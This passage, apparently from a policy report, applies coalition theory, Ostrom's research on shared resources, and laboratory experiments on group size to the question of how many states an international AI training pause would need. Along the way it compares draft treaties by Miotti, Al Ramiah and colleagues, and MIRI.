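When each pause is worth little, all five states must join for the treaty to work, and they do, but it achieves almost nothing. Two states can gain on their own when each pause is worth a lot, so the other three stay out. The number of states matters here even though *k* does not depend on it. With fifty states and a benefit of 2, the treaty would still stop at four members and secure only 376 of a possible 4,700.

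Barrett reached this result under strong assumptions. He assumed that all countries were identical and that treaty members chose their cuts together to maximise their joint gain, before outsiders responded. If one member left, the rest adjusted their cuts in their own interest but did nothing further to punish it. No country paid another to join or restricted trade with those that stayed out. Barrett reached a similar conclusion for countries that face the same choice repeatedly, because they won't carry out punishments that leave them worse off than resuming cooperation would.

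Several of these assumptions may fail for an AI pause. If a pause is a weakest-link good, *k* is close to *n*, and nearly every capable state has to join. Rivalry also makes the stable treaty larger. With ten states and the harm from racing set at 1, the treaty would need six members to start, and all six would stay because each would know that leaving would end the treaty.

Penalties could enlarge the coalition further. In the example without rivalry, a state always loses 4 by joining, because it gives up 6 and gets 2 back. If the members could deny outsiders something worth more than 4, such as access to advanced chips, every state would join.

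A treaty can also require a minimum number of ratifications before it takes effect. If fifty states agreed that nobody would pause until all fifty had ratified, each would gain 94 if they all did and nothing otherwise. But the rule would be hard to keep to, because once forty-nine had ratified, they could gain 92 each by pausing without the last state, and the last state would know it. A threshold well above *k* therefore gives states a reason to hold out. If the threshold is below *k*, the treaty can take effect with so few members that they will regret joining.

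### Whom the draft treaties would require

Advocates of a pause have made very different choices about membership. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, drafted a treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) that any state could sign and that would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification. The draft names no required members, so two countries without large data centres could bring it into force. Miotti drew partly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which could not enter into force until the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other states had ratified it.

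A low threshold for entry into force would give supporters a legal text quickly, and others could join later. But the first members might end up worse off. The draft bans developing, possessing or using AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That covers the leading models now in use, so even a country that trains no frontier models would have to give up something valuable. In the example, two pausing states would each lose 2, and they would lose 10 each if eight others kept racing. A member could withdraw with six months' notice if events connected with AI put its supreme interests at risk.

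The compute "pause button" that Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed in 2025 is a system of controls with no membership clause. Its production limits would start with the governments that control the chip supply. Al Ramiah and colleagues list the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples of those that might divide quotas among their manufacturers. They suggest that a council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations could decide who may buy chips. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, and it isn't on their list of quota-setters.

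This design changes which coalition has to gain. Suppliers can restrict a country's training without its consent, so the relevant *k* is the number of suppliers needed to make the restriction work. Those suppliers would lose sales, and each could profit by selling to customers that the others had refused. Once China made enough of its own chips, restricting its training would require its consent.

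The fullest draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that no agreement would be viable unless both the United States and China joined. They estimate that an American pause alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would probably last a couple of years before somebody else did. On these estimates, a pause needs both countries, but the two alone aren't enough over a longer period.

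The MIRI draft separates the states that decide from the states that comply. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would set policy by consensus and pay the regular budget. The council could later admit other members. The draft aims for worldwide membership, but Scher and colleagues want only a few states to have a say over changes so that the rules can keep up with the technology. Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

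States that stayed out couldn't simply enjoy the benefits, because members would deny them AI chips and chip-making equipment, and could use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force against a dangerous project. Members could keep using existing models, although new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. They would therefore give up less than under Miotti's draft, which reduces *k*. If each state gave up 3 instead of 6 by pausing in the example without rivalry, two states would be enough.

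Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to any of this. Even if both were, the United States or China could block a surprise inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, because the two-member council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose surprise inspections were the model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a much larger council votes to stop it. The draft relies partly on each country's intelligence services to make up for this weakness.

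## What did Ostrom find about size, inequality and institutions?

A coalition that would gain from a pause still has to keep its own members from cheating. Olson thought large groups could do this only with coercion or separate rewards, and many economists assumed a government would have to supply the coercion. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) described farmers, herders and fishers who had shared water, pasture and fishing grounds for generations under rules they made and enforced themselves.

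A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep anyone from using, and whatever one user takes is no longer there for the others. The biologist Garrett Hardin (not Russell Hardin, who wrote *Collective Action*) argued in 1968 that herders who share a pasture will keep adding animals until they ruin it. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) says that until the 1980s many scholars presumed that users could not organise themselves, and often recommended government control or private ownership.

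Ostrom accepted that each user of a shared resource is tempted to take too much. But real users often talk to each other and change the rules, which the herders in Garrett Hardin's story never do. She assumed that people make mistakes, care about norms, and will follow a burdensome rule as long as most others seem to follow it. Such people need an easy way to find out what the others are doing. Monitoring seems to raise the same problem again, because watching the neighbours and reporting cheats benefits everyone, so each user is tempted to leave it to others. Some of the groups she studied had solved this by organising their work so that users watched each other while doing it.

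### Water turns in Valencia

Farmers around Valencia, in eastern Spain, irrigate their fields from canals that branch off the Turia River. Levine, an American scholar of civic life, writes that they have shared this scarce water since before 1238, through the Christian conquest, a civil war and fascism. Eighty-four farmers on two linked canals met in 1435 and approved written rules on who had a right to water, who would maintain the canals and what fines cheats would pay.

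When water is short, it passes from farm to farm in a fixed order. Each farmer takes what the crops need when the water arrives, and anyone who misses a turn waits for the next round. The farmer whose turn is ending would like to keep the gate open longer, and the next in line would like to start early, but each is present and can see what the other does. In the passages Rosano collects from the book, Ostrom describes this monitoring as a by-product of the farmers' wish to use their own turns fully.

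Close watching also lets a group keep its fines low. Suppose a stolen hour of water is worth 10 to a farmer, and *p* is the chance that somebody notices the theft. A fine deters the theft if it exceeds 10/*p*. With a neighbour at the gate, *p* might be 0.9, so a fine of just over 11 is enough. If *p* were 0.05, the fine would have to exceed 200, and farmers might well refuse to impose that on someone they knew.

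The farmers on each canal also elect a chief officer, who oversees guards. These officers meet as a court every Thursday morning outside the cathedral. They question both sides in public, without lawyers, and decide on the spot. The officer from the canal in question takes no part in the decision. The farmers watch the guards as well as each other, so one lazy guard doesn't leave the water unprotected.

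In the long-lived groups that Ostrom studied, a first offence usually brought only a small fine, sometimes smaller than the gain from cheating. Fines rose for serious or repeated offences, and in some places a persistent offender could eventually lose the right to use the resource. Ostrom thought a small fine worked mainly by reminding a farmer who had cheated in a bad week that people were watching, and by reassuring the others that they weren't the only ones obeying. It would not stop a determined thief, but a heavy fine for a single lapse might have made an honest neighbour resentful.

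Ostrom used fifteenth-century books of fines from Castellón, a nearby irrigation system, to estimate that about 200 water thefts were recorded for some 25,000 opportunities to steal, a rate of 0.8%. The true rate must have been higher, because the books list only the thieves who were caught.

The Swiss village of Törbel makes cheating easy to detect in another way. A 1517 rule forbids families from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed over the winter. The village already counts the cows to work out each family's share of the cheese, and the official who fines offenders keeps half the money. A cap on compute has a similar appeal, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge what a model might do.

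Levine adds that the Valencian system is now disappearing, as farmers move into the city and suburbs spread over the fields. The rules had survived several changes of regime, but they depended on people who expected to need the water for years.

### Why medium-sized groups often did best

Ostrom came to think it was a mistake to study group size apart from the things it affects, and she suspected that the effect of size was curved. Two studies of forests support her.

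Villages in the Kumaon hills of northern India manage forests through elected councils, which can hire guards. Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal compared 28 of these councils in *Group Size and Collective Action* (2001) and found that medium-sized groups were the most successful at providing guards. They explained this with a model in which guarding has a large fixed cost, while keeping people from taking more than their share gets harder as the group grows.

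As an invented example, suppose a guard costs 60 a year and each household owes 2 a year, but the share of households that pay falls steadily from nearly all in a tiny village to none in a village of 200. A village of 20 households then collects 36, a village of 100 collects 100, and a village of 180 collects 36. Villages with 37 to 163 households can afford the guard.

A chapter on the Kumaon councils published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, adds that getting a group to act is different from achieving what the group wants. It attributes the success of larger groups to their relations with other groups. A few households may agree quickly but still be unable to keep the next village out of their forest. Similarly, two governments could agree on a pause but be unable to stop a third from training.

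Kumaon's villages are much larger than any likely group of AI powers. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*, studied groups of 1 to 16 households in Wolong, a panda reserve in south-west China. In 2001 the reserve began paying households to guard parcels of forest against illegal logging. Officials assigned the households to groups, and cut a whole group's pay if they found logging that nobody in it had reported. From a survey of 156 households, Yang and colleagues estimated that households put in the most work, about nine days a year each, in groups of eight or nine.

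Satellite maps of 151 parcels showed a similar pattern. With other factors at their averages, forest cover grew most, by 15.8% between 2001 and 2007, where nine households shared a parcel. The published coefficients imply gains of about 11% for groups of two, 15% for groups of six and 10% for groups of sixteen.

Yang and colleagues thought two opposing effects produced this peak. Each additional household made a member about 15% more likely to do no guarding, but it also strengthened enforcement inside the group by about 10%, and strong enforcement reduced free riding by 52%. On average, then, the extra enforcement offsets only about a third of the extra free riding, so the averages can't explain why effort rises until the group reaches nine. For that, the balance between the two effects would have to change with group size. Yang and colleagues suggest that it does, but their figures don't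 show it.

Officials also assigned parcels non-randomly, giving larger groups the more distant ones for slightly higher pay. Yang and colleagues tested for this and found it did not account for the peak. A bigger obstacle to applying the result elsewhere is that an outside bureau formed the groups, paid them and checked their work.

Even so, the Wolong study is one of the few field studies that compare groups of two with groups of six, and the groups of six did better. Whether states would follow the same pattern depends on what small groups lack, which in forests is often money or labour. The United States and China could easily afford inspectors for everyone, so they don't need more members to share that cost. They might still need other countries for things that money can't quickly buy, such as Dutch control over the sale of chip-making machines.

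A group's size can also be a result of its success. In *Heterogeneity, Group Size and Collective Action* (2004), Amy Poteete and Ostrom drew together studies by researchers who use the same survey methods in forests in many countries. They concluded that size has a curved relationship with at least some kinds of collective action, and that a group's size may reflect how well its institutions work. A group with good rules can limit its membership or absorb newcomers, while a badly run group may lose people.

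Atlas of Science's *A tipping point in the size of human groups for successful cooperation* describes research on hundreds of communities in the Italian Alps that shared forests and pastures. Between the thirteenth and nineteenth centuries the region's population more than doubled, but the average community stayed about the same size because groups that grew too large deliberately split. AI powers could not solve the problem by splitting into smaller groups. If their number grew from two to ten and they signed five separate treaties in pairs, each state would still be exposed to the eight outside its own treaty.

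### Which differences helped and which hurt

Hardin argued that, in theory, inequality can help a group because a few members with large stakes will act for everyone. Robert Wade found something like this in *Village Republics* (1988), a study of 31 irrigated villages in south India. Villages near the ends of canals, where water was least reliable, were most likely to have a council with its own fund and guards. The larger landowners who ran these councils had enough land at risk to make the effort worthwhile. But Pranab Bardhan found in 2000, from a survey of 48 irrigation communities in the same part of India, that farmers cooperated less where landholdings were more unequal.

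Jean-Marie Baland and Jean-Philippe Platteau argued in *The Ambiguous Impact of Inequality on Local Resource Management* (1999) that a rich user of a shared resource may gain enough to start a scheme to manage it, while poorer users gain too little to want to obey its rules. Similarly, a government with a great deal at stake in an AI pause could pay for the negotiations and the inspectors, but states that gained little would still have to stop training.

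The effect of unequal power depends even more on circumstances. Farmers at the head of a canal can take all the water before it reaches those at the tail. In *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons* (1993), Ostrom and Roy Gardner studied farmers' irrigation systems in Nepal. Many of these have dams of stones and branches that floods regularly wash away. The farmers at the head need the others' labour to rebuild the dam, so those at the tail can demand a fair share of the water. Where donors had built permanent concrete dams, the farmers at the head no longer needed help, and the sharing tended to become less equal.

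The United States and China are both losing economic leverage over each other. China needs American chips less as it builds its own, and American companies would have less reason to lobby for good relations if they stopped expecting to sell in China.

Differences of culture or wealth within a group need not matter if its rules take them into account. In 2001, George Varughese and Ostrom compared 18 groups of forest users in the hills of Nepal. Differences in caste and ethnicity, wealth, and distance from the forest did not strongly predict how much the members did together. Some groups had designed rules to deal with these differences, usually because the people who controlled the rules stood to gain. Poteete and Ostrom likewise concluded that institutions can reduce differences within a group or compensate for them.

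Private information about what each member would give up is harder to overcome. When several firms drill into one oil reservoir, they can recover more oil if a single operator runs the whole field. To arrange this, they must agree on each firm's share, but each firm knows more about its own wells than the others do. Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins found that in 1975 only 38% of Oklahoma's oil and 20% of Texas's came from fields that firms had fully combined. Many groups failed to agree even though their members were profit-seeking firms with courts to enforce their contracts. Governments negotiating a pause would have the same trouble, since each would hide how close its companies were to a breakthrough.

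Researchers have studied differences in belief less, but Ostrom described one case that resembles an AI race. Cities and companies near Los Angeles pumped water from shared underground basins, and each hurried to pump more before the others did. Nobody knew how much a basin could safely yield. In 1937 Pasadena sued the city of Alhambra and 29 other users of one basin, and the court asked a state agency to measure it. Once they had the agency's figures, all but one of the users agreed in 1943 to cut their pumping in proportion. A body that both Washington and Beijing trusted to estimate the danger of further training could help in the same way, although the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened is much harder to measure than the water level in a well.

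### The eight design principles

Ostrom looked for rules that all the successful groups shared and found none. Some groups fined cheats in cash, for example, and others in saké. She proposed eight design principles that describe more generally what the rules had in common. Cox and colleagues later compared these principles with evidence from 91 studies, including 77 separately coded cases, and split three of the principles into two parts each. The table uses their counts to show how often groups succeeded with and without each condition.

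| Design principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| It is clear where the resource ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2. Rules on use fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Users' benefits are in proportion to what they contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
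| 4. Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties are graduated | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Outside governments let users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Larger systems are organised in layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

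Every condition was associated with success, although the evidence for layers of governance was only marginally significant. Most of the criticism was theoretical. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means strong support, the nine purely theoretical works averaged 2.33, while the detailed case studies averaged 3.85.

These figures can't show that the principles caused the success. Groups that already get on well may find it easier to agree on fines or appoint guards. Problems can also lead a group to adopt a principle. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 Indian forests where those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in trouble. Many cases also lacked information on several principles, so Cox and colleagues had to test each one separately. A principle that looks important alone might matter little in a group that already meets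 the other seven.

### Could states meet these conditions?

A pause could have a clear list of members and of the data centres large enough to matter, though it would be less clear who was using rented chips. The boundary of the resource has no good counterpart, because the states would share a margin of safety that each dangerous training run might use up, and that margin has no physical edge like that of a villagers' wood.

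An expert panel that revised the cap as algorithms improved would help the rules fit current circumstances. Matching benefits to contributions would be much harder, though it is one of the best-supported conditions in the table. The United States and China would give up the most training, while every country would benefit from the added safety. The MIRI draft partly compensates those two countries by giving them control of the Executive Council, but that leaves most states unable to help change the rules they must follow. It would be easier to design an agreement that either matched benefits to contributions or gave every state a say in the rules than one that did both.

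Cox and colleagues found that success was most strongly linked to having monitors who are users themselves or answer to users. States could meet this condition with international inspectors whom the members appoint and can dismiss. Each government's intelligence services would watch both the inspectors and the rival. The United States and China could also imitate the farmer waiting at the gate by stationing inspectors permanently in each other's largest data centres. Chip makers come closer to monitoring as a by-product, because they learn who is buying through ordinary sales. But they would lose money by reporting a good customer, whereas a farmer who reports a thief gets more water.

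Graduated penalties would suit small breaches, such as a late declaration or a training run slightly above the limit. Members might first publish the breach, then reduce the offender's supply of chips. Starting with a mild penalty makes sense if each additional run adds only a little to the risk. If a single run could cause the catastrophe, a mild first penalty would come too late.

The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 could become an easy way to discuss suspected breaches, but unlike the court in Valencia, it could not rule against either government. Organising in layers would be easier, since each government could police its own companies and report to an international body, much as each canal has its own guards.

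Governments don't need permission to organise, because nobody can forbid two sovereign states to make an agreement. Permission does matter for AI companies, which might need their governments to exempt them from competition law if they wanted to agree on a limit among themselves.

### From villages to states

*Local commons and global interdependence* (Keohane and Ostrom, 1995) brought together scholars who study cooperation among states and scholars who study cooperation among villagers. States have no higher authority to enforce their agreements, and villagers far from any official may have none either. Researchers in the two fields had independently found groups that governed themselves through shared norms and rules instead of central control. If villagers can keep an agreement without outside enforcement, the lack of a world government does not by itself make an AI pause impossible.

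The contributors also considered the dangers of applying lessons from one scale to the other, and how the number of actors and the differences between them affect cooperation. Lisa Martin argued that differences can help states cooperate, because states that care about different issues can trade concessions. For example, China might accept limits on training in return for a concession on trade. Farmers who all want the same water have less to exchange. But such trades need institutions that make both sides' promises believable.

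This comparison also understates the help villagers get from the state. Even where no official enforces their rules, a state usually protects their property and discourages them from settling quarrels by force. Ostrom's seventh principle assumes a government that could interfere. In the Los Angeles case, the users got their facts through a court. The water company that refused to sign had to obey the court's judgment anyway, whereas no court could bind a state that refused to join a pause.

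Villagers also deal with each other far more often than governments would under a pause. A farmer who gets water every two weeks has about 25 chances a year to see whether the neighbours keep the rules. If a rule works badly, the group can change it after a poor harvest. Governments might have only a few years before somebody trained a dangerous system, and they could not learn from a failure that ended in catastrophe. They could create more chances to build trust, for example by exchanging chip counts every month or by starting with a short pause and extending it. But good behaviour in these small steps would be weak evidence of what a government would do when it could win a decisive lead by cheating.

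Survival can be at stake for farmers as well as states, since a family that missed its turn for water in a drought could lose its food for the winter. But a farmer who steals water has to face the same neighbours and the same court the following Thursday, whereas a state that cheated its way to a decisive lead might not have to face anyone. Graduated penalties work only if the group is still strong enough after a first offence to punish a second.

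## What do experiments show about group size?

Villages of different sizes also differ in wealth, history and rules, so field studies can't easily isolate the effect of group size. In a laboratory, researchers can change group size while holding other conditions constant, but their results depend heavily on which conditions they choose to hold constant.

### The public goods game

Most of these experiments use the public goods game. Each player gets some tokens, decides privately how many to put into a group account, and keeps the rest. A kept token pays only its owner, while a token in the group account pays every player the same amount, whoever put it there. The marginal per capita return ("the return" from here on) is what a player gets back from contributing a token, divided by what the token would have paid if kept. The players face a dilemma if the return is below 1 but the return times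 the number of players is above 1.

In *Cooperation in Small Groups*, Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013) gave each player 20 tokens a round. Each token put in the group account earned every player 3 points. A kept token earned its owner 4 points in some groups and 10 in others, so contributing a token returned 0.75 or 0.3 times as much to the player as keeping it. The table shows what each player in a group of four earns in a round if all four contribute all their tokens, and if all four contribute none.

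| Situation | Points at a return of 0.75 | Points at a return of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | 240 | 240 |
| Nobody contributes | 80 | 200 |
| Only this player keeps their tokens | 260 | 380 |
| Only this player contributes | 60 | 60 |

The return also determines *k*, the size of the smallest coalition whose members gain by contributing. At 0.75, two contributors earn 120 each, more than the 80 they would get if nobody contributed, so *k* is 2. At 0.3, three contributors earn only 180 each, less than the 200 they would get if nobody contributed, so *k* is 4 and the whole group has to take part.

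### More players, or a smaller share for each

As a group grows, each member's return may stay the same, or it may shrink because more people divide the same total. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) separated these effects by comparing groups of 4 and 10 at different returns. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) added groups of 40 and 100. The table gives the average share of tokens that players contributed over ten rounds, which Nosenzo and colleagues calculated from the original data.

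| Players | 1988, return 0.3 | 1988, return 0.75 | 1994, return 0.3 | 1994, return 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 50% | 18% | 43% |
| 10 | 29% | 46% | 26% | 44% |
| 40 | – | – | 44% | 39% |
| 100 | – | – | 40% | 38% |

At a return of 0.75, group size made no significant difference to contributions. At 0.3, larger groups contributed more, the opposite of the prediction usually attributed to Olson.

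But Olson's main argument was about members who divide a fixed benefit, and the same table supports that argument. A token worth 1 to a player who keeps it is worth 3 in total when contributed, whether four players get 0.75 each or ten get 0.3 each. When ten players divided this benefit instead of four, contributions fell from 50% to 29% in 1988 and from 43% to 26% in 1994. Contributions held up in the groups where each newcomer gained as much as the existing members did, a case Olson had put in a footnote.

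Isaac and colleagues could not afford to pay groups of 100 in cash, so they gave the students extra credit worth up to three points on their final grade. Each round lasted several days, and the computer entered a contribution of zero for anyone who forgot to log in. These missed turns made up 35–45% of decisions in the groups of 100 during the second half of the game, so the students who did take part contributed more on average than the group averages, which include the zeros. Three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single session contributed more than the groups of 40 that played for credit.

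### Two players compared with eight

Results from groups of 4 and 100 are of limited use for predicting whether two governments would cooperate better than six. Nosenzo and colleagues tested smaller groups. Their 364 students played anonymously for ten rounds and could not talk to each other. Groups of two or three would lose by contributing at a return of 0.3, so they played only with the higher return.

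| Players | Average contribution, return 0.3 | Average contribution, return 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 72% |
| 3 | – | 55% |
| 4 | 11% | 65% |
| 8 | 23% | 49% |

At the low return, groups of eight did better than groups of four. One possible reason is that contributors come out ahead once four people contribute, which requires everyone in a group of four but only half of a group of eight.

At the high return, pairs did best. Players in groups of every size began by contributing between 71% and 77% of their tokens. Pairs stayed near that level until the final round, while contributions in the larger groups fell, fastest in the groups of eight. Nosenzo and colleagues mention an older explanation, the "bad apple" hypothesis that many people cooperate only while everyone else does. If one person in five never cooperates, a group of two has a 64% chance of including no such person, compared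 with 41% for a group of four and 17% for a group of eight.

The difference between two players and eight is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between two and four could be. Groups of three also contributed less than groups of four, which no simple theory of group size predicts. Groups of eight contributed less, but each token benefited more people. Based on the averages, a player in a group of eight earned about 276 points a round, compared with 109 for a player in a pair.

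### Groups of up to 100

A return of 0.75 or 0.3 is too high to test Olson's claim about latent groups, because one token then makes a visible difference to everyone. In *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues used returns as low as 0.02. They linked laboratories at four German universities over the internet so that up to 100 people could play together for cash. A total of 5,160 people took part.

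Groups of 100 with a return of 0.04 contributed 22.8% of their money on average, not significantly less than the 26.9% from groups of eight with a return of 0.25. Weimann and colleagues concluded that Olson was wrong about large groups. But a contribution was worth twice as much in total to the groups of 100 as to the groups of eight. When the total was the same, groups of 100 contributed only half as much as groups of eight. The table arranges some of their results by the total value of a contribution.

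| Total value to the group of contributing 1 | Players (return) | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20 (0.06) | 12.0% |
| 1.2 | 30 (0.04) | 10.3% |
| 1.2 | 60 (0.02) | 11.1% |
| 2.0 | 8 (0.25) | 26.9% |
| 2.0 | 100 (0.02) | 13.4% |
| 2.4 | 40 (0.06) | 19.0% |
| 2.4 | 60 (0.04) | 20.2% |
| 3.6 | 30 (0.12) | 25.6% |
| 3.6 | 60 (0.06) | 26.0% |

Dividing a fixed benefit among more people seems to matter a lot when the group goes from eight players to a hundred, but hardly at all when it goes from twenty to sixty.

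These results also count against Russell Hardin's view that only *k* matters. At a return of 0.04, *k* is 26 however many people play, but average contributions rose from 10.3% in groups of 30 to 15.5% in groups of 40, 20.2% in groups of 60 and 22.8% in groups of 100. Players may find it more promising to contribute when 26 of 100 would be enough than when 26 of 30 have to join. Weimann and colleagues prefer another explanation, that people contribute more when the benefit of cooperation is more obvious. They measure how obvious it is by how far the return exceeds the lowest return at which the group gains anything. This measure fits most of the data better than *k* as a share of the group does, but in the group averages it fits better only if its effect levels off as the measure grows.

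Olson was partly right about how such groups end up. The groups of 100 with a return of 0.02 contributed 32% in the first round and 3.7% in the tenth. Contributions in groups of eight also fell, from 42% to 13%. A theory that assumes selfish players predicts the last round much better than the first.

### Privileged groups and punishment

Reuben and Riedl (2008) used groups of three to test Olson's claim about privileged groups in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*. Each player in a normal group had a return of 0.5, while one player in each privileged group had a return of 1.5 and would earn the most by contributing everything, whatever the others did.

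Each group had 60 tokens a round. Privileged groups contributed 26.0 of them on average and normal groups 12.6, so Olson was right that having a favoured player helps. The other two members contributed about as much as players in normal groups, 4.5 tokens each compared with 4.2. The favoured player contributed 17 of 20 tokens on average, but less after rounds in which the others had contributed little. Reuben and Riedl think the favoured player held back to discipline the others, even though doing so cost that player money.

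In other sessions, players could punish each other after seeing who had contributed what. A player could give up one token to take three from somebody else. Contributions rose to 47.2 tokens in normal groups but only to 37.1 in privileged groups. After being punished, players with low returns increased their contributions less in privileged groups, where one member profited more than they did. They also tended to punish the favoured player in the early rounds, however much that player had contributed. The favoured players mostly punished others without regard to who had contributed less.

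Punishment also used up tokens. Based on the published averages, an ordinary member of a privileged group ended up with about 24 tokens a round when punishment was possible and about 28.5 when it was not, while the favoured player's earnings rose from about 42 to 52 when punishment was possible. The group as a whole was barely better off, and the gains went to the member who already had the most. If a government stood to gain far more than others from a pause, its penalties might cause similar resentment.

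Xu, Cadsby and colleagues compared groups of 4 and 40 in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*. They found that punishment still worked well in the larger groups if each player's return stayed the same, but lost much of its effect if the players divided a fixed total.

### Sellers who restrain their output

Oligopoly experiments resemble a pause more than public goods games do, because they test mutual restraint. In the usual version, players act as firms, each deciding how much to produce, and face the same temptation as the members of Olson's cartel.

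Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, compared markets with two, three, four and five sellers. Pairs sometimes restrained their output, while groups of three tended to produce the Nash amount, at which no seller can gain by changing only its own output. Groups of four and five never restrained output, and typically produced the Nash amount or more. Extra time does not seem to make larger groups much more cooperative. In markets that ran for 1,200 rounds, pairs slowly became more cooperative, but no group of four did so permanently.

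This is the clearest laboratory evidence that very small groups are better at mutual restraint, but adding sellers also changes what each seller can gain. Suppose the price is 81 minus total output and each unit costs 1 to produce.

| Profit per seller | 2 sellers | 4 sellers |
|---|---|---|
| All restrain their output | 800 | 400 |
| All produce the Nash amount | 711 | 256 |
| One cheats while the others restrain (the cheat's profit) | 900 | 625 |

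A seller who cheats gains 100 in a pair but 225 in a group of four. If the sellers punish cheating by permanently returning to the Nash amount, they can sustain cooperation only if each values the next round at least 53% as much as the present one in a pair, and at least 61% as much in a group of four.

Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, separated the effect of the number of sellers from the effect of these incentives. They changed the profit formula so that neither the gain from restraint nor the gain from cheating varied between markets of two, three and four sellers. Average output and profit then did not depend on the number of sellers, though highly cooperative and highly competitive markets were both more common among pairs. With the standard formula, they still found more restraint in pairs than in groups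 of four.

Larger groups of sellers may therefore fail because the temptation to cheat is greater, not because more people are harder to coordinate. The number of sellers still matters in an ordinary market, where adding sellers increases the temptation. But if penalties removed that extra temptation, four members might be about as reliable as two.

Communication also helps larger groups. Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann (2012) ran markets in which two, four, six or eight sellers set prices, and let some groups exchange messages. Talking raised profits in groups of every size. The gain was largest in medium-sized groups, because pairs often kept prices high without talking, and large groups struggled to keep prices high even when they could talk. Groups that had talked kept cooperating after the experimenters stopped the messages.

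Pooled results show the same contrast between public goods games and oligopoly games. In a meta-analysis of 27 public goods experiments, Jennifer Zelmer (2003) found that larger groups contributed slightly more, though the evidence was weak. Niklas Horstmann and colleagues (2018) combined oligopoly experiments and found more restraint among two sellers than among three or four. These findings are compatible because the public goods game involves what Olson called an inclusive good, while the oligopoly game involves an exclusive one.

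### Games with a catastrophe threshold

In other experiments, players avoid a disaster only if their total contributions reach a threshold. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) had groups of ten play such a game, and let them announce targets and pledges first. When players knew the threshold was 150 tokens, most groups contributed enough. When they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about the disaster's severity made little difference.

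A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose each of ten players would lose 15 in a disaster, contributing a token costs 1, and 50 tokens will prevent the disaster. If the others have contributed 45, the last player can avoid losing 15 by contributing 5. This is a trust game, since everyone wants to contribute if the rest do. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Each token then reduces the risk by one percentage point, which is worth 0.15 to the player who contributes it and 1.50 to the group. The uncertainty makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody gains by contributing, although all ten would be better off if everyone contributed 10.

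If the threshold were known to lie between 45 and 55 tokens, each token within that range would reduce the risk by ten percentage points and be worth 1.50 to its contributor. A member would therefore gain by contributing once the others had contributed 45. With these numbers, the dilemma disappears when the range is narrower than 15 tokens. In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg reported a sharp dividing line of this kind. Groups usually failed when the range was wide and often succeeded when it was narrow.

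Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues (2011) studied inequality in a threshold game with groups of six. Each player started with €40, and the group had to contribute €120 over ten rounds or face a 50% chance that everyone would lose whatever they had left. In the unequal groups, the computer made three players contribute €4 in each of the first three rounds and the other three contribute nothing, which left three players with €28 and three with €40. Some groups could also announce what they intended to contribute.

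| Groups that reached the target, out of 10 | No announcements | With announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 | 7 |
| Unequal players | 2 | 6 |

With only ten groups in each condition, any single comparison could be due to chance. The unequal groups that succeeded tended to be those whose richer players contributed more early on and reduced the gap. In Reuben and Riedl's experiment, by contrast, the favoured player contributed a lot and the others still held back, perhaps because that player profited from every token contributed.

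Neither threshold experiment varied the number of players, so neither shows whether two would do better than ten. They do show that groups of six or ten can avoid a disaster without an outside authority. If governments resembled Barrett and Dannenberg's players, a trusted estimate of how much more training would be dangerous might help them more than limiting the agreement to fewer members. Similar figures settled the pumping dispute near Los Angeles.

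### From students to governments

Most of these players were students who earned £12 to £15, or a similar sum in euros, for about an hour. The results are therefore better evidence about which conditions help cooperation than about how much governments would cooperate. Pairs contributed 72% of their tokens, for example, but that is not an estimate of the chance that two governments would agree on a pause. Still, if people respond to their own share of the benefit even when it is a few pence, it would be surprising for governments to ignore theirs.

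Experience may change the effect of group size. Israel Waichman and colleagues (2014) found more restraint among two sellers than among three when they could not communicate, but the difference was not significant among managers. Managers still differ from governments, which answer to voters or a ruling party and can take months over a decision that a player makes in thirty seconds.

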